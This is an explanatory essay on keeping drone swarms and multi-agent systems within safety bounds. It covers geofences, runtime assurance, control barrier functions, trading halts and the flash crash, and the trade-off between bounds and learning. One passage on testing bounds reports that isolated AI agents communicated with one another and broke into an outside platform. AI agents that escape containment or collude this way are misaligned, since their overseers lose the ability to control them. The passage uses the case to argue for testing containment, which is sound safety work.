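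Stopping a swarm can be dangerous even when every drone obeys. At a show in Orlando in December 2024, drones collided soon after take-off and one struck a child in the face and chest. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the pilot considered pausing the show but judged it safer for the audience to let the remaining drones finish, because of their flight paths and the steps needed to pause the show and recover them. They landed without further incident, although nobody can know what a pause would have done.

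The same report describes how the geofence failed. The operator had not sent the drones the file with their final flight paths, and the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees, which shifts a point 100 metres from the centre of rotation by about 12 metres. The rotation put the geofence too close to the audience, and the operator had also set it at 5 metres instead of the usual 1. A misplaced geofence can let a drone reach people without triggering a shutdown.

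Ground robots and software agents can also be dangerous when they stop. A robot that halts in a doorway during an evacuation blocks the exit. An agent that stops halfway through moving records between databases may leave some of them in neither. For each stage of a mission, the team needs to decide in advance whether the robots or agents should stop at once or finish the current step first.

### Actions people can undo

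Reversible actions limit the harm from mistakes that nobody stops in time. A software agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or schedule a payment for the next day. A search drone that only takes photographs does little that would need to be undone, but one that drops medicine may hit someone or deliver the wrong drug.

The delay before an action becomes permanent must be longer than the time people need to notice a mistake. Even then, a large swarm can make so many changes that undoing them is impractical. If 1,000 agents each edit one file a minute and a person notices the error after an hour, there are 60,000 edits to review. Later edits may depend on earlier ones, so restoring one file can break another. Some harm is irreversible from the start. If an agent sends a company's passwords to a stranger, the company can change them, but it cannot take back whatever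 the stranger has already copied.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets, where people and trading programs react to one another's orders, have used stop commands and reversible actions for decades. Because exchanges record every trade, markets are the best-documented case of many agents producing behaviour that none of them intended.

On 6 May 2010, a trader set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Its designer may have meant this rate to limit the program's effect on the price, since selling a small share of a busy market should not move the price much, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth.

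This happened in the flash crash, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which draws on the official report. Between 2.41 and 2.44 pm, selling pushed the futures down by about 3%. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, that volume alone required the program to sell about 2,430 more contracts, even though its own earlier sales had helped cause the trading.

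The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which kept falling to absurd prices. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel the most extreme trades, more than 20,000 in all. Cancelling a trade did not always restore a trader's original position, because someone who had bought one share and sold another to balance it could be left with only one of the two trades.

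Regulators then introduced halts for single shares. If a share's price swung 10% within five minutes, every US exchange stopped trading it for five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). This closed a gap in the earlier protection, since a pause on one exchange does little if the share keeps trading on others.

### When a halt draws traders towards it

A trading halt is a kind of safe state, and it gives people time to think. *Critical Market Crashes* describes the usual argument for halts, which is that brokers can contact their clients, take new instructions and collect more money to cover losses. But traders cannot sell during a halt, so those who expect one have a reason to sell first. Their sales push the price closer to the threshold that triggers the halt and give others the same reason to sell, which researchers call the magnet effect.

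The feedback can be written with one number. Let g be the extra fall that nervous sellers cause for each point of fall that has already happened. If g is below 1, an initial fall grows to

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − g)

Suppose a market is down 4%, trading halts at 5%, and bad news takes off another 0.1 points. Each point of decline prompts selling that takes off a further g points. If g is 0.5, the market falls by 0.2 points in total and trading continues. If g is 0.9, it falls by 1 point, which triggers the halt. If g is 1 or more, the selling sustains itself. g is low far from the threshold, where few people hurry to sell, but it may rise as the market nears the threshold and more people try to sell before the halt. The halt rule then helps cause the fall it was meant to interrupt.

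China tried a market-wide halt in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese shares, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on 4 January, its first day in use, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the opening. Regulators suspended it from 8 January. After each 15-minute pause, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next morning, which gave traders a strong reason to sell immediately. But prices were already under pressure that week, so the two closures do not show how much of the selling the rule caused.

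Research on the magnet effect is divided. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) cites a study of the Tehran stock exchange in which institutional investors contributed more to the effect than other investors, but it reports that price limits had a calming effect on Chinese shares. These limits restrict how far a single share can move, so a worried trader can still sell other shares. A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares at once, so findings about price limits may not apply to it.

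Simulated traders allow a cleaner but less realistic comparison. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that price limits and halts prevented falls about equally well when both used the same price range and time window. However, under the price limit, sell orders piled up around the lowest permitted price and kept the price from rising again. The paper also cites earlier work in which traders hurried to sell as an index neared the level that would trigger a halt, so the halt sometimes brought on a sharp fall.

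Evidence from the 1987 crash is weaker. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict trading halts and some of the largest total losses. But three countries are a small sample, and other differences between their markets could explain the losses.

This research shows that a bound sometimes produces emergent behaviour of its own. The magnet effect requires agents that anticipate the bound and gain by acting before it applies. A drone with fixed rules and no information about the stop threshold cannot rush to act before the threshold is reached, but agents that plan or learn might. Suppose 100 software agents share a budget of $1,000, and all of them must stop when the money runs out. As the balance falls, each agent can gain by spending before the others, and the group may use up the budget sooner than it would have without a visible limit. Giving each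 agent its own $10 removes the reason to hurry, but an agent with a difficult task may then run out while others have money they do not need.

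## Keeping the bounds in force during operation

A rule such as "stay inside the polygon" protects the people outside only if a machine or a person can tell that a drone is about to leave and stop it in time. Engineers add a mechanism for this, separate from the swarm's own rules, that watches each drone and overrides it when necessary.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance uses a simple, trusted monitor to override a complex controller when the system is about to cross a bound. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with the case of a student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft. At the third call, an automatic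 system rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In the F-16 the complex controller was a person. In a swarm it is the program that makes each drone flock and search. The following cycle repeats throughout the flight:

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as flying north at 8 metres per second.
2. The monitor predicts the drone's position and speed a moment later if it carries out that action.
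3. If the drone could still stay within its bounds from there, a switch passes the action on unchanged.
4. Otherwise the switch replaces it with a command from a simple backup controller, such as "brake and hover".

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) writes the switching rule as a formula, which in plain symbols is

u_actual = u_planned, if the predicted state is in the safe set
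u_actual = u_backup, otherwise

The safe set is smaller than the set of states that obey the bound. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second towards a fence 10 metres away. It is still inside the permitted area, but if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared it needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it cannot stop before the fence. A monitor that only checked whether the drone was inside would report no problem until the drone had left.

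Engineers can derive a formula for the safe set beforehand, or the onboard computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every cycle and check whether it ends safely. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the forecast may become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

This design suits swarms well because engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. They don't need to predict what the flocking rules will do, or repeat the verification when someone changes those rules. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that relies on this to let remote users run their own programs on its robots, with a safety filter that corrects any command that would cause a collision. In the flights near Bordeaux, Verdoucq and colleagues likewise left the geofence to a commercial flight-control system separate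 from the swarm controller they were testing.

The guarantee holds only if the drone behaves as the monitor's model predicts and the monitor finishes its calculation in time. Phillips and colleagues allowed 5 milliseconds to calculate each drone's box of reachable positions, but in the first flights the calculation took up to 16 milliseconds because the program started another round of refinement whenever any time remained. They then made the program estimate how long the next round would take before starting it, which cut the longest calculation to 5.3 milliseconds. The overrun did no harm because the monitor checked only every half second, but a tighter schedule might have left no time to compare boxes.

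The backup is usually one of the safe states, such as hovering or landing. The engineer must also decide when the complex controller gets control back. Some systems return it as soon as the danger has passed, which can make a drone brake, resume and brake again. Others wait for a release, as with Phillips and colleagues' drones, which hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear.

### Control barrier functions

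Braking to a halt is a crude response when slowing down a little would do. A control barrier function makes smaller corrections possible. It is a function h(x) of the system's state x, chosen so that h(x) ≥ 0 throughout the safe set and h(x) < 0 outside it. For two robots that must stay at least a distance D apart, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, use

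h = (distance between the robots)² − D²

and require that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition limits how fast h may fall. When h is large the robots may approach each other quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks along with h and reaches zero at the edge of the safe set. Robots that start in the safe set therefore stay there.

With D = 5 metres and γ = 1 per second, the limits for two search drones are as follows.

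| Distance apart | h | Fastest permitted closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 875 | 14.6 m/s |
| 13 m | 144 | 5.5 m/s |
| 7 m | 24 | 1.7 m/s |
| 5 m | 0 | 0 |

The controller then looks for the action closest to the planned one that meets the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_planned‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

If the planned action meets the condition, the drone carries it out unchanged. Two drones flying straight at each other at 8 metres per second close at 16, so the filter begins to slow them when they are about 33 metres apart. Each may fly at 7.3 metres per second when they are 30 metres apart, and at 2.8 when they are 13 metres apart. Two drones flying side by side on parallel courses are not closing, so the filter does not slow them.

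The value of γ has to be low enough that the drones can brake as hard as it requires. In this example, each drone has to brake at up to about 4 metres per second squared, which is within its limit of 5. Doubling γ would let the drones come within 17 metres of each other before the first correction, but each would then have to brake at almost 9. This problem doesn't appear in the simple version of the method, which assumes that robots can change speed instantly.

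### 435 pairs and the jams they cause

The condition applies to each of the 435 pairs among thirty drones. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) computes the smallest correction for all the robots together, but this requires a central computer, which a swarm does not have. Grover and colleagues split each condition equally between the two robots, so each search drone would solve its own small problem with 29 conditions. Most of these have no effect in practice. Two drones 100 metres apart, for example, are allowed to close at 50 metres per second, far faster than they can, so a drone can concentrate on its near neighbours as long as it knows which ones they are.

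In the simulations reported in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), drones collided in all 720 runs without a safety filter of this general kind and in none with it. The filter made the drones 14–23% slower to get into formation. Across all the experiments, drones under the main controller overlapped slightly in 5 of 21,088 runs. Four of those runs involved jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, where the filter repeatedly found no action that satisfied all its conditions and used the least bad one. This may happen when a drone has one neighbour ahead and another close behind, because braking for the one ahead brings it nearer the one behind. How to build a filter that stays safe in jams is still an open problem.

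Filters can also cause deadlock, in which robots stop short of their goals and stay there. Suppose two drones meet head-on, each with its destination behind the other. The smallest correction is always to slow down, never to turn aside, so they stop 5 metres apart. Grover and colleagues proved that the filter always deadlocks two robots lined up with their goals in this way, even if one is programmed to pursue its goal more aggressively. Three of their real Khepera robots also deadlocked, and someone had to intervene. Deadlocked robots are at the edge of the safe set, so the filter keeps them safe but prevents them from completing the task.

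A small random push can free the robots, but they may jam again. Grover and colleagues designed a procedure that provably gets two or three robots out of deadlock, and *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator of when robots need such help. Another remedy is to decide in advance which robot tends to give way. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) does this for warehouse robots crossing at a junction and proves that no deadlock can occur under certain conditions. However, a central controller has to collect every robot's position and speed, the robots travel only along straight corridors, and the tests were simulations.

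A deadlock among the search drones can endanger people as well as delay the search. Hovering drains the batteries, so drones that jam together will later have to land together, perhaps over the volunteer who attracted them.

### How wide a geofence buffer must be

A drone needs room to stop before it reaches the edge of its permitted area. The room consists of the distance it covers before it starts to brake and the distance it covers while braking:

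buffer = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

where v is its speed over the ground, t the delay and a the braking rate. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, based on a guide from the German aviation authority, uses the same two terms. It expresses the braking rate through the angle at which a multicopter tilts to slow itself, and 5 metres per second squared corresponds to about 27 degrees.

| Case | Reaction | Braking | Buffer |
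|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 1 s delay | 15 m | 22.5 m | 37.5 m |
| 8 m/s, 1 s delay | 8 m | 6.4 m | 14.4 m |
| 8 m/s with a 5 m/s tailwind, 1 s delay | 13 m | 16.9 m | 29.9 m |
| 8 m/s, 2.8 s delay | 22.4 m | 6.4 m | 28.8 m |

Slowing the search drones from 15 to 8 metres per second reduces the buffer by more than half, but a moderate tailwind cancels most of that reduction, as does a message delay of 2.8 seconds, about the longest in Phillips and colleagues' flights. The delay is a good reason to put the geofence on the drone itself, so that the drone does not have to wait for an order from the ground.

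The calculator adds allowances for position error. If these total 5 metres, the buffer at 8 metres per second is 19.4 metres in still air. The camera covers 20 metres on each side of the drone, so the drone can still search right up to the boundary. At 15 metres per second, the buffer is 37.5 metres even without those allowances, and drones that turned back there would leave a strip 17.5 metres wide unsearched. Around a square search area of 4 square kilometres, the strip would cover 0.14 square kilometres, or 3.5% of the area.

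The buffer corresponds to SORA's contingency volume, which the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* puts off limits in normal operation. A swarm that regularly turns round in the buffer has less margin left when something fails.

A drone that loses power cannot brake, so regulators ask for a second buffer on the ground outside the boundary. Under Traficom's basic one-to-one rule, this buffer must be at least as wide as the drone is high, so a search drone at 60 metres needs at least 60 metres of clear ground beyond the boundary. Ignoring air resistance, the drone would take 3.5 seconds to fall. In that time it would travel 28 metres sideways at 8 metres per second, or 52 metres at 15 metres per second, so the rule leaves some room for wind.

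### When no drone sees the whole swarm

A drone can measure its own speed and its distance from a fence, but it senses only what is near it, so it cannot directly measure how many drones are above the same footpath or how many are still working.

Some limits on the group follow from limits on pairs. If every two drones stay at least 50 metres apart horizontally, no more than seven can fit in any circle with a radius of 50 metres, one in the middle and six round the edge. Each drone can keep its distance without counting the others. Limits on pairs cannot be used to detect that the swarm has fallen below its minimum of 21 working drones, so either a ground station has to collect reports or the drones have to pass a count from neighbour to neighbour, which will be slightly out of date.

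Even limits on pairs of robots can fail when each robot checks them separately. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that mixes each robot's planned action with a backup manoeuvre and keeps as much of the plan as is safe. In one version, each robot chose its own mixture and assumed that its neighbours would choose the same one. When two neighbours chose differently, they carried out a combination that neither had checked. In simulation, such combinations failed the safety test in 13 of 50 trials with 20 robots and in 26 of 50 trials with 30.

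Kim and colleagues fixed this by making all robots linked by close encounters use the same mixture. No combination failed after that, but with 30 robots the share of close-encounter control steps that used the full backup manoeuvre rose from 0.7% to 8.6%. The final filter kept every pair of robots apart in all 150 trials. A controller using barrier conditions alone broke the separation limit in 86% of the trials with 30 robots, although slightly more of its robots reached their goals (90.2%, compared with 85.6% for the filter).

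Both controllers were also tested on five real wheeled robots, set up to brake and turn differently, which crossed a shared space at up to 0.3 metres per second. The robots collided with the barrier conditions alone but reached their goals safely with the filter. This is a useful demonstration, but a test of five slow robots on a floor doesn't show that the filter would keep thirty drones safe in wind.

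### When position or radio is lost

A geofence acts on the drone's calculated position. If that position is wrong, the fence may let the drone leave the permitted area or stop it well inside. The Sydney drones whose motors cut out at the geofence show how dangerous this can be when many drones depend on the same signal.

One response is to limit how uncertain a drone's position may become. In *SwarmNxt* (2026), which describes an open platform for drone swarms, a safety program on each drone triggers a landing if the drone leaves its permitted zone or its position estimate becomes too uncertain. Another is to keep the drones farther apart as the error grows. If each drone's position may be off by 1.5 metres, guaranteeing a true gap of 5 metres requires a measured gap of 8, and with errors of 15 metres it requires 35. Thirty drones spread evenly over 4 square kilometres are about 365 metres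 apart and have room for this, but a tight formation does not.

How the safety mechanism uses a poor position estimate also matters. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two methods for small drones with degraded satellite positioning, whose controllers had learned to avoid other aircraft. Both methods used the same worst-case estimate of where the other aircraft might be. Overriding the controller's actions with a barrier condition gave no measurable improvement, while giving the controller the estimate and letting it respond cut near mid-air collisions by 90%. The barrier condition covered only the next step, so it disrupted avoidance manoeuvres that took several steps.

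This result is awkward for runtime assurance, which is appealing because it doesn't require trusting the complex controller. The better method worked because the controller could already avoid others, and it would not help if a controller did not respond to the warning. For search drones, it would make sense to correct the controller's information first and keep an override for the last few seconds.

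Loss of radio is harder to interpret, because a silent drone may be far away, switched off or about to collide. Phillips and colleagues' drones missed about 40% of one another's messages, so a drone that braked at every gap would hardly move. Instead, they treated each message as valid until its four-second forecast expired. A drone is then very likely to hear from any one neighbour in time, but in a swarm of thirty it would still lack a current forecast from at least one other drone about a quarter of the time, even if losses are independent. With only six neighbours, the figure falls to 6%. The drones could therefore be programmed to brake only when they lose contact with a neighbour last heard from nearby, but they would then miss a silent drone arriving from farther away. Their simulator had not shown the scale of the problem, because it modelled a perfect network.

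Small drones may depend on radio for their safety calculation. In a laboratory test in *MROPE* (2026), four tiny quadrotors followed a ground robot among four obstacles in an indoor arena 9 metres by 4. They could not run the safety calculation on board, so a workstation ran it and sent them commands 100 times a second. The workstation met its deadlines, but if the link broke outdoors, the drones would lose both the safety calculation and their commands. Drones like these need at least a simple onboard response, such as landing when the commands stop.

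*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes controllers that learn to imitate a central safety filter during training and then fly without one. One version also needs no messages and relies only on local sensing. The controllers flew groups of three and five real quadrotors indoors, though a motion-capture system and a ground computer still supplied the drones' observations. The mathematical limit on collisions depends on whether training covered the situations that arise in flight. This could be a good way to improve the swarm's own behaviour, but it leaves nothing independent of the controllers to enforce the bound.

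### One operator and thirty drones

People are too slow to enforce most of these bounds themselves. A search drone covers 80 metres in the ten seconds an operator might take to notice a warning, find the right drone on the screen and respond. The instructor over Arizona was watching only one aircraft and knew what was wrong, but could not intervene.

The number of drones makes this worse. Suppose each of the thirty drones needs attention once every ten minutes and each alert takes 30 seconds to handle. The operator then gets three alerts a minute, which take 90 seconds to handle. By the end of a 15-minute mission, the operator has dealt with 30 alerts and 15 are still waiting. If a gust or a radio fault affects every drone, all thirty alerts arrive at once.

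A partial answer is to sort alerts and handle most of them automatically. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, proposes monitors at three levels: on each drone, on a more capable drone that gathers reports from a group, and at the control station. An alert about a small calibration error in one drone would stay at the lowest level, while an alert about an attack on the whole control system would go straight to the station. This should shorten the queue of alerts, but a fault that looks minor on one drone may be serious for the group if thirty drones have it, so the middle level has to count minor faults as well as pass on major ones.

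The operator is then free to make slower decisions, such as whether to end the mission or release drones that have braked. If two drones stopped because both were heading for the same point, releasing them without changing their instructions will send them back towards it.

Operators can make mistakes, so the safety mechanism should check human commands too. In *HI-GVF* (2025), a person helps steer a group of robots, and a barrier condition adjusts each robot's final velocity to prevent collisions. An operator may still need to override the mechanism, for example to send a drone across the fence and out of a rescue helicopter's way. Hobbs and colleagues list the ability to switch the safety mechanism off among the things designers must consider. For a swarm, the switch should release one drone at a time, for a limited period, so that one mistake cannot remove the fence for all thirty drones.

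### Testing whether a bound holds

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated and broke into an outside platform, as METR (2026) reported in August. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) adds that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that such agents will stay inside their test environments. Operators therefore cannot rely on a bound to contain agents unless they test it.

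Testing a bound means trying to break it, as Phillips and colleagues did when they ordered eight drones to the same point. The search team could fly a drone at the fence at full speed with the wind behind it, silence its radio, give it a false position, and time how long the operator takes to respond. It should run these tests over empty ground with a wide margin, and repeat them after every update that affects the drone's motion, sensors or safety software.

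Even if thirty test flights all stop in time at the fence, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. At that rate, if a fault sent all thirty drones towards the road, about three would cross it. The ground beyond the fence therefore still has to be clear.

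## What the bounds cost in learning and adaptation

A fence that reliably stops the search drones short of the road protects drivers, but it also prevents the drones from reaching a missing person who has crawled across the road, and it leaves the team with no record of how the swarm behaves near traffic. Tighter bounds can make a swarm less useful during a mission and leave less to learn from afterwards. A bound can limit the swarm's adaptation, deprive its learning algorithm of data, or prevent its makers from finding out how it behaves. It can do any one of these without the others, although people often treat them as a single effect.

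### Three separate losses

Bounds also limit how a swarm can adapt during a mission. Suppose smoke from a bonfire hides one corner of the farm, and the drones could see under it from the next field. The geofence keeps them out, so the corner stays unsearched. This can happen even to a swarm whose rules never change. The safety filter in the formation simulations described earlier also had a drawback, because it slowed the drones down. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, describes military planners as caught between "governing too much and governing too little", because the emergent behaviour that lets a swarm handle surprises also makes it hard to control.

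Bounding a swarm limits the data its learning algorithm receives. If the swarm flies only in calm daylight, the algorithm gets no examples of dusk or gusts. A bound can also bias the data. *Designing Self-Organization in the Physical Realm* (Hamann, Schranz and colleagues, 2021) introduces a collection of articles on taking swarms out of the laboratory. In one of them, Tarapore and colleagues point out that robots in a small arena are forced to meet often, whereas robots on a real task, such as sampling soil across a forest, are far apart. Drones that learned to search in a small pen might come to rely on neighbours that would seldom be within reach in open country.

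Bounds deprive a swarm's makers of knowledge about how it behaves, whether or not the swarm itself learns. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) illustrates this with two water baths, each tested for a day against similar disturbances. The better bath holds its temperature so steadily that its temperature record gives no information about the heat or cold that reached it. Similarly, if a team's drones land before every gust, the team cannot tell from the flight log whether the swarm would have coped. The team can recover some of this knowledge by logging the wind and every intervention by the safety monitor, but only for conditions the drones met.

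A bound can cause one of these losses without the other. If the makers have already tested the drones in a wind tunnel, a wind limit keeps little from them, but a learning algorithm may still lack examples of thirty drones in a gust. A swarm with fixed rules has no learning algorithm, so it loses no training examples. *Designing robot swarms* (Garzón Ramos and Hauert, 2024) treats it as an open question whether a swarm in the real world should follow static rules or learn and adapt, so the size of the algorithm's loss depends on a choice that designers have not yet settled.

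### The argument for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky makes the general case against excessive caution in *Searching for Safety*. He argues that taking risks makes life safer, and that it is usually better to learn from errors how to recover in better shape than to prevent them. *Trial Without Error* (1979), an earlier letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, summarizes the reasoning. People improve a technology by finding and correcting its errors. If they need a guarantee against error before they try anything, they can't try anything new, because nobody knows beforehand how it will turn out. With fewer trials, they have fewer mistakes to learn from and leave more errors uncorrected.

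Wildavsky adds that people can imagine endlessly more harms than have happened, and that guarding against all of them uses up the resources a society would need to respond to a harm nobody imagined. Uniform precautions also concentrate risk, because any error in them is repeated everywhere.

The argument is strongest for swarms because a team cannot find every emergent risk by analysis and has to run the swarm to find the rest. A tight bound may keep a fault hidden until the swarm is larger or more widely used, when a failure does more harm. For example, the gathering robots that can jam in groups of four would have shown no fault for years under a limit of three.

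Ashby's law of requisite variety gives a separate reason to expect a cost, and it applies even to a swarm that never learns. Variety here means the number of different possibilities. Ashby describes a game in which one player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Suppose there are r disturbances and c responses, and that any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. A given outcome then appears at most once under each response, so at most c disturbances can lead to it. The responding player therefore cannot reduce the number of outcomes below

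r ÷ c

or, with each variety measured as a logarithm,

V_outcomes ≥ V_disturbances − V_responses

With 12 disturbances and four responses, at least three different outcomes will occur, however well the player chooses. If only one of those outcomes is safe, some disturbances will cause harm. A capability bound that removes two of the responses, say climbing away and leaving the area, raises the minimum to six outcomes.

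But a bound on the mission reduces the number of disturbances. If it removes six of the 12, two responses again give a minimum of three outcomes. The law therefore supports matching the bounds to one another more than it supports loosening them. Ashby also allows for physical protection, such as a tortoise's shell. If each response produces the same outcome for k different disturbances, the minimum falls to r ÷ (c × k), where r is the number of disturbances and c is the number of responses. Propeller guards that make a light brush with a branch as harmless as no contact would have this effect.

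The law also has limits as evidence about real machines. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth can lead designers to miss options. Ashby largely agrees about its status, writing that it does not depend on experiment and concerns the possible arrangements of a table. Real environments may not fit such a table. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopaedia article, gives the example of a bacterium that uses only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, to find food and avoid poisons in a complex environment.

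After 1,000 hours of observing individual ants, Bogatyreva and Shillerov proposed a model in which a group can be in only 27 states (*Robot Swarms in an Uncertain World*). They argue that engineers could program the paths between these states and so get "adaptability, but not beyond predictability". If they are right, confining a swarm to these states would take away little of its ability to adapt. But the states describe the group and not its surroundings, so a swarm could be in a known state in an unfamiliar place.

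### Errors that are too costly to learn from

The reply to Wildavsky is that people learn from an error only if they survive it, notice it and may try again. Suppose each unrestricted mission has a 1% chance of killing someone, and the first death ends the project. The chance that the project ends within 300 missions is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

so the team will almost certainly never apply the lesson.

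Wildavsky accepts much of this. According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, he agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In an earlier article, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Sanford Weiner write that when the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In the 1979 letter he recommends guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and relying on resilience for the rest. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about which dangers warrant prevention and who has to show that a particular danger does.

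They may also disagree about who should bear the burden. Wildavsky writes that pioneers bear the burdens of early development, which is fair enough when the pioneer is the pilot. With a swarm, a volunteer in a hedgerow may be injured while the maker learns from the accident. Later users benefit from the lesson too, but that does not compensate the volunteer.

People can learn from errors that do no harm, which weakens the case for loosening every kind of bound. A mission bound that keeps the swarm out of a condition prevents both the harm and the lesson. A capability bound often makes the error milder, for example by slowing a collision. A bound on the consequences of failure lets the error happen in full but protects people from it. At Vivid Sydney, 89 drones came down and no one reported an injury, so investigators have a real failure of a large fleet to study. An exclusion zone or an empty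 field may therefore preserve most of what Wildavsky wants from trial and error, though it requires land and time.

### What 300 missions can reveal

How much information a mission bound removes depends mainly on how rare it makes the condition of interest. Suppose the search drones would meet a violent gust in 1 of every 200 missions if they flew in all weathers. With the wind limit they stay on the ground on windy days, but forecasts are sometimes wrong, so they still meet one in 1 of every 2,000. If each mission has the same independent chance p of such a gust, the chance of meeting at least one in n missions is

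1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| | All weathers | With the wind limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per mission | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected gusts in 300 missions | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Chance of at least one in 300 missions | 78% | 14% |
| Chance of at least three in 300 missions | 19% | 0.05% |
| Missions needed for a 95% chance of one | 598 | 5,990 |

The bound makes a single encounter five to six times less likely and three encounters nearly 400 times less likely. The makers may recognize a problem from one gust, but a learning algorithm usually needs repeated examples, so the loss of data can be much greater than the loss of warning.

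The team can also read too much into a clean record. If it flies 300 missions without an accident, it can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 1% per mission, but only for the mix of conditions it flew in. With the wind limit, there is an 86% chance that this mix included no violent gusts.

None of this matters if the swarm will never meet such a gust again. Ignorance has a cost only when the swarm flies into the condition unprepared, and a simple comparison shows when it is worth finding out early. Suppose one encounter teaches the team everything it needs, and that later encounters are then harmless. Let c_now be the cost of that encounter during the 300 missions, c_later the cost of a first encounter afterwards, and q the chance that the swarm will meet the condition afterwards. Flying in all weathers raises the chance of an early encounter by 64 percentage points, from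 14% to 78%. It adds 0.64 × c_now to the expected cost now and saves 0.64 × q × c_later, so it pays only if

c_now < q × c_later

Suppose an unexpected gust brings down two drones. If the team will fly another 1,000 missions on the same farms with the same wind limit, q is 39%, and the right-hand side is 0.8 drones. Flying in bad weather to learn about gusts would then lose more drones than it saves. If the team will move to a mountain valley where 1 mission in 20 meets a violent gust, q is over 99% within 100 missions, but the two sides are about equal, because the team could learn the same lesson in the valley by losing the same number of drones. Learning early saves drones if the later failure would be worse, for instance if the team will by then fly 300 drones and lose twenty to a gust.

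The comparison counts only drones. If a falling drone could kill a volunteer, c_now may be too large for any later saving to justify. The comparison also ignores other ways to learn. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (Vega, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that very simple simulators can guide experiments with real swarms even when the reality gap is large, so part of the lesson may be learned without a flight.

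### Training a swarm under constraints

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its controller to earn more. To add a safety constraint, engineers usually give harmful events a cost as well, and ask the algorithm to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where d is the amount of harm they will tolerate. A common method subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight that rises for as long as the agents exceed d. The limit applies to an average, so a swarm can satisfy it and still collide on a particular day. A filter that overrides each dangerous action is stricter.

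The best controller that meets the constraint cannot outperform the best controller overall, because it is also available without the constraint. This is the mathematical basis for the claim that safety reduces performance. But no real training run finds the best controller, and a constraint can help or hinder the search.

A simplified example shows how a constraint can speed up learning or slow it down. Suppose 1 controller in 1,000 does the task well and the algorithm tries controllers at random, so it needs 1,000 tries on average. A constraint that rules out 90% of all controllers but only half of the good ones raises the share of good ones to 1 in 200, which makes the search five times shorter. If it rules out the same 90% of controllers overall but 99% of the good ones, their share falls to 1 in 10,000 and the search takes ten times longer. In a search mission, forbidding collisions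 probably speeds up learning, since a swarm that keeps colliding rarely searches well. Forbidding drones to come within 100 metres of each other might slow learning down if the task requires two drones to inspect the same ditch.

Bounds on real machines also prevent crashes, so the machines can make more flights to learn from. Suppose a team has thirty drones and no money to replace them. If each drone has a 10% chance of being wrecked on every flight, it lasts ten flights on average, and the fleet makes about 300 flights in all. A bound that reduces the chance to 1% allows about 3,000. If the same bound makes encounters with violent gusts ten times rarer, from 1 flight in 200 to 1 in 2,000, the fleet can still expect 1.5 encounters in total. The bound therefore doesn't reduce the expected number of these rare encounters, and it allows ten times as many ordinary flights, although collecting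 them takes ten times as long.

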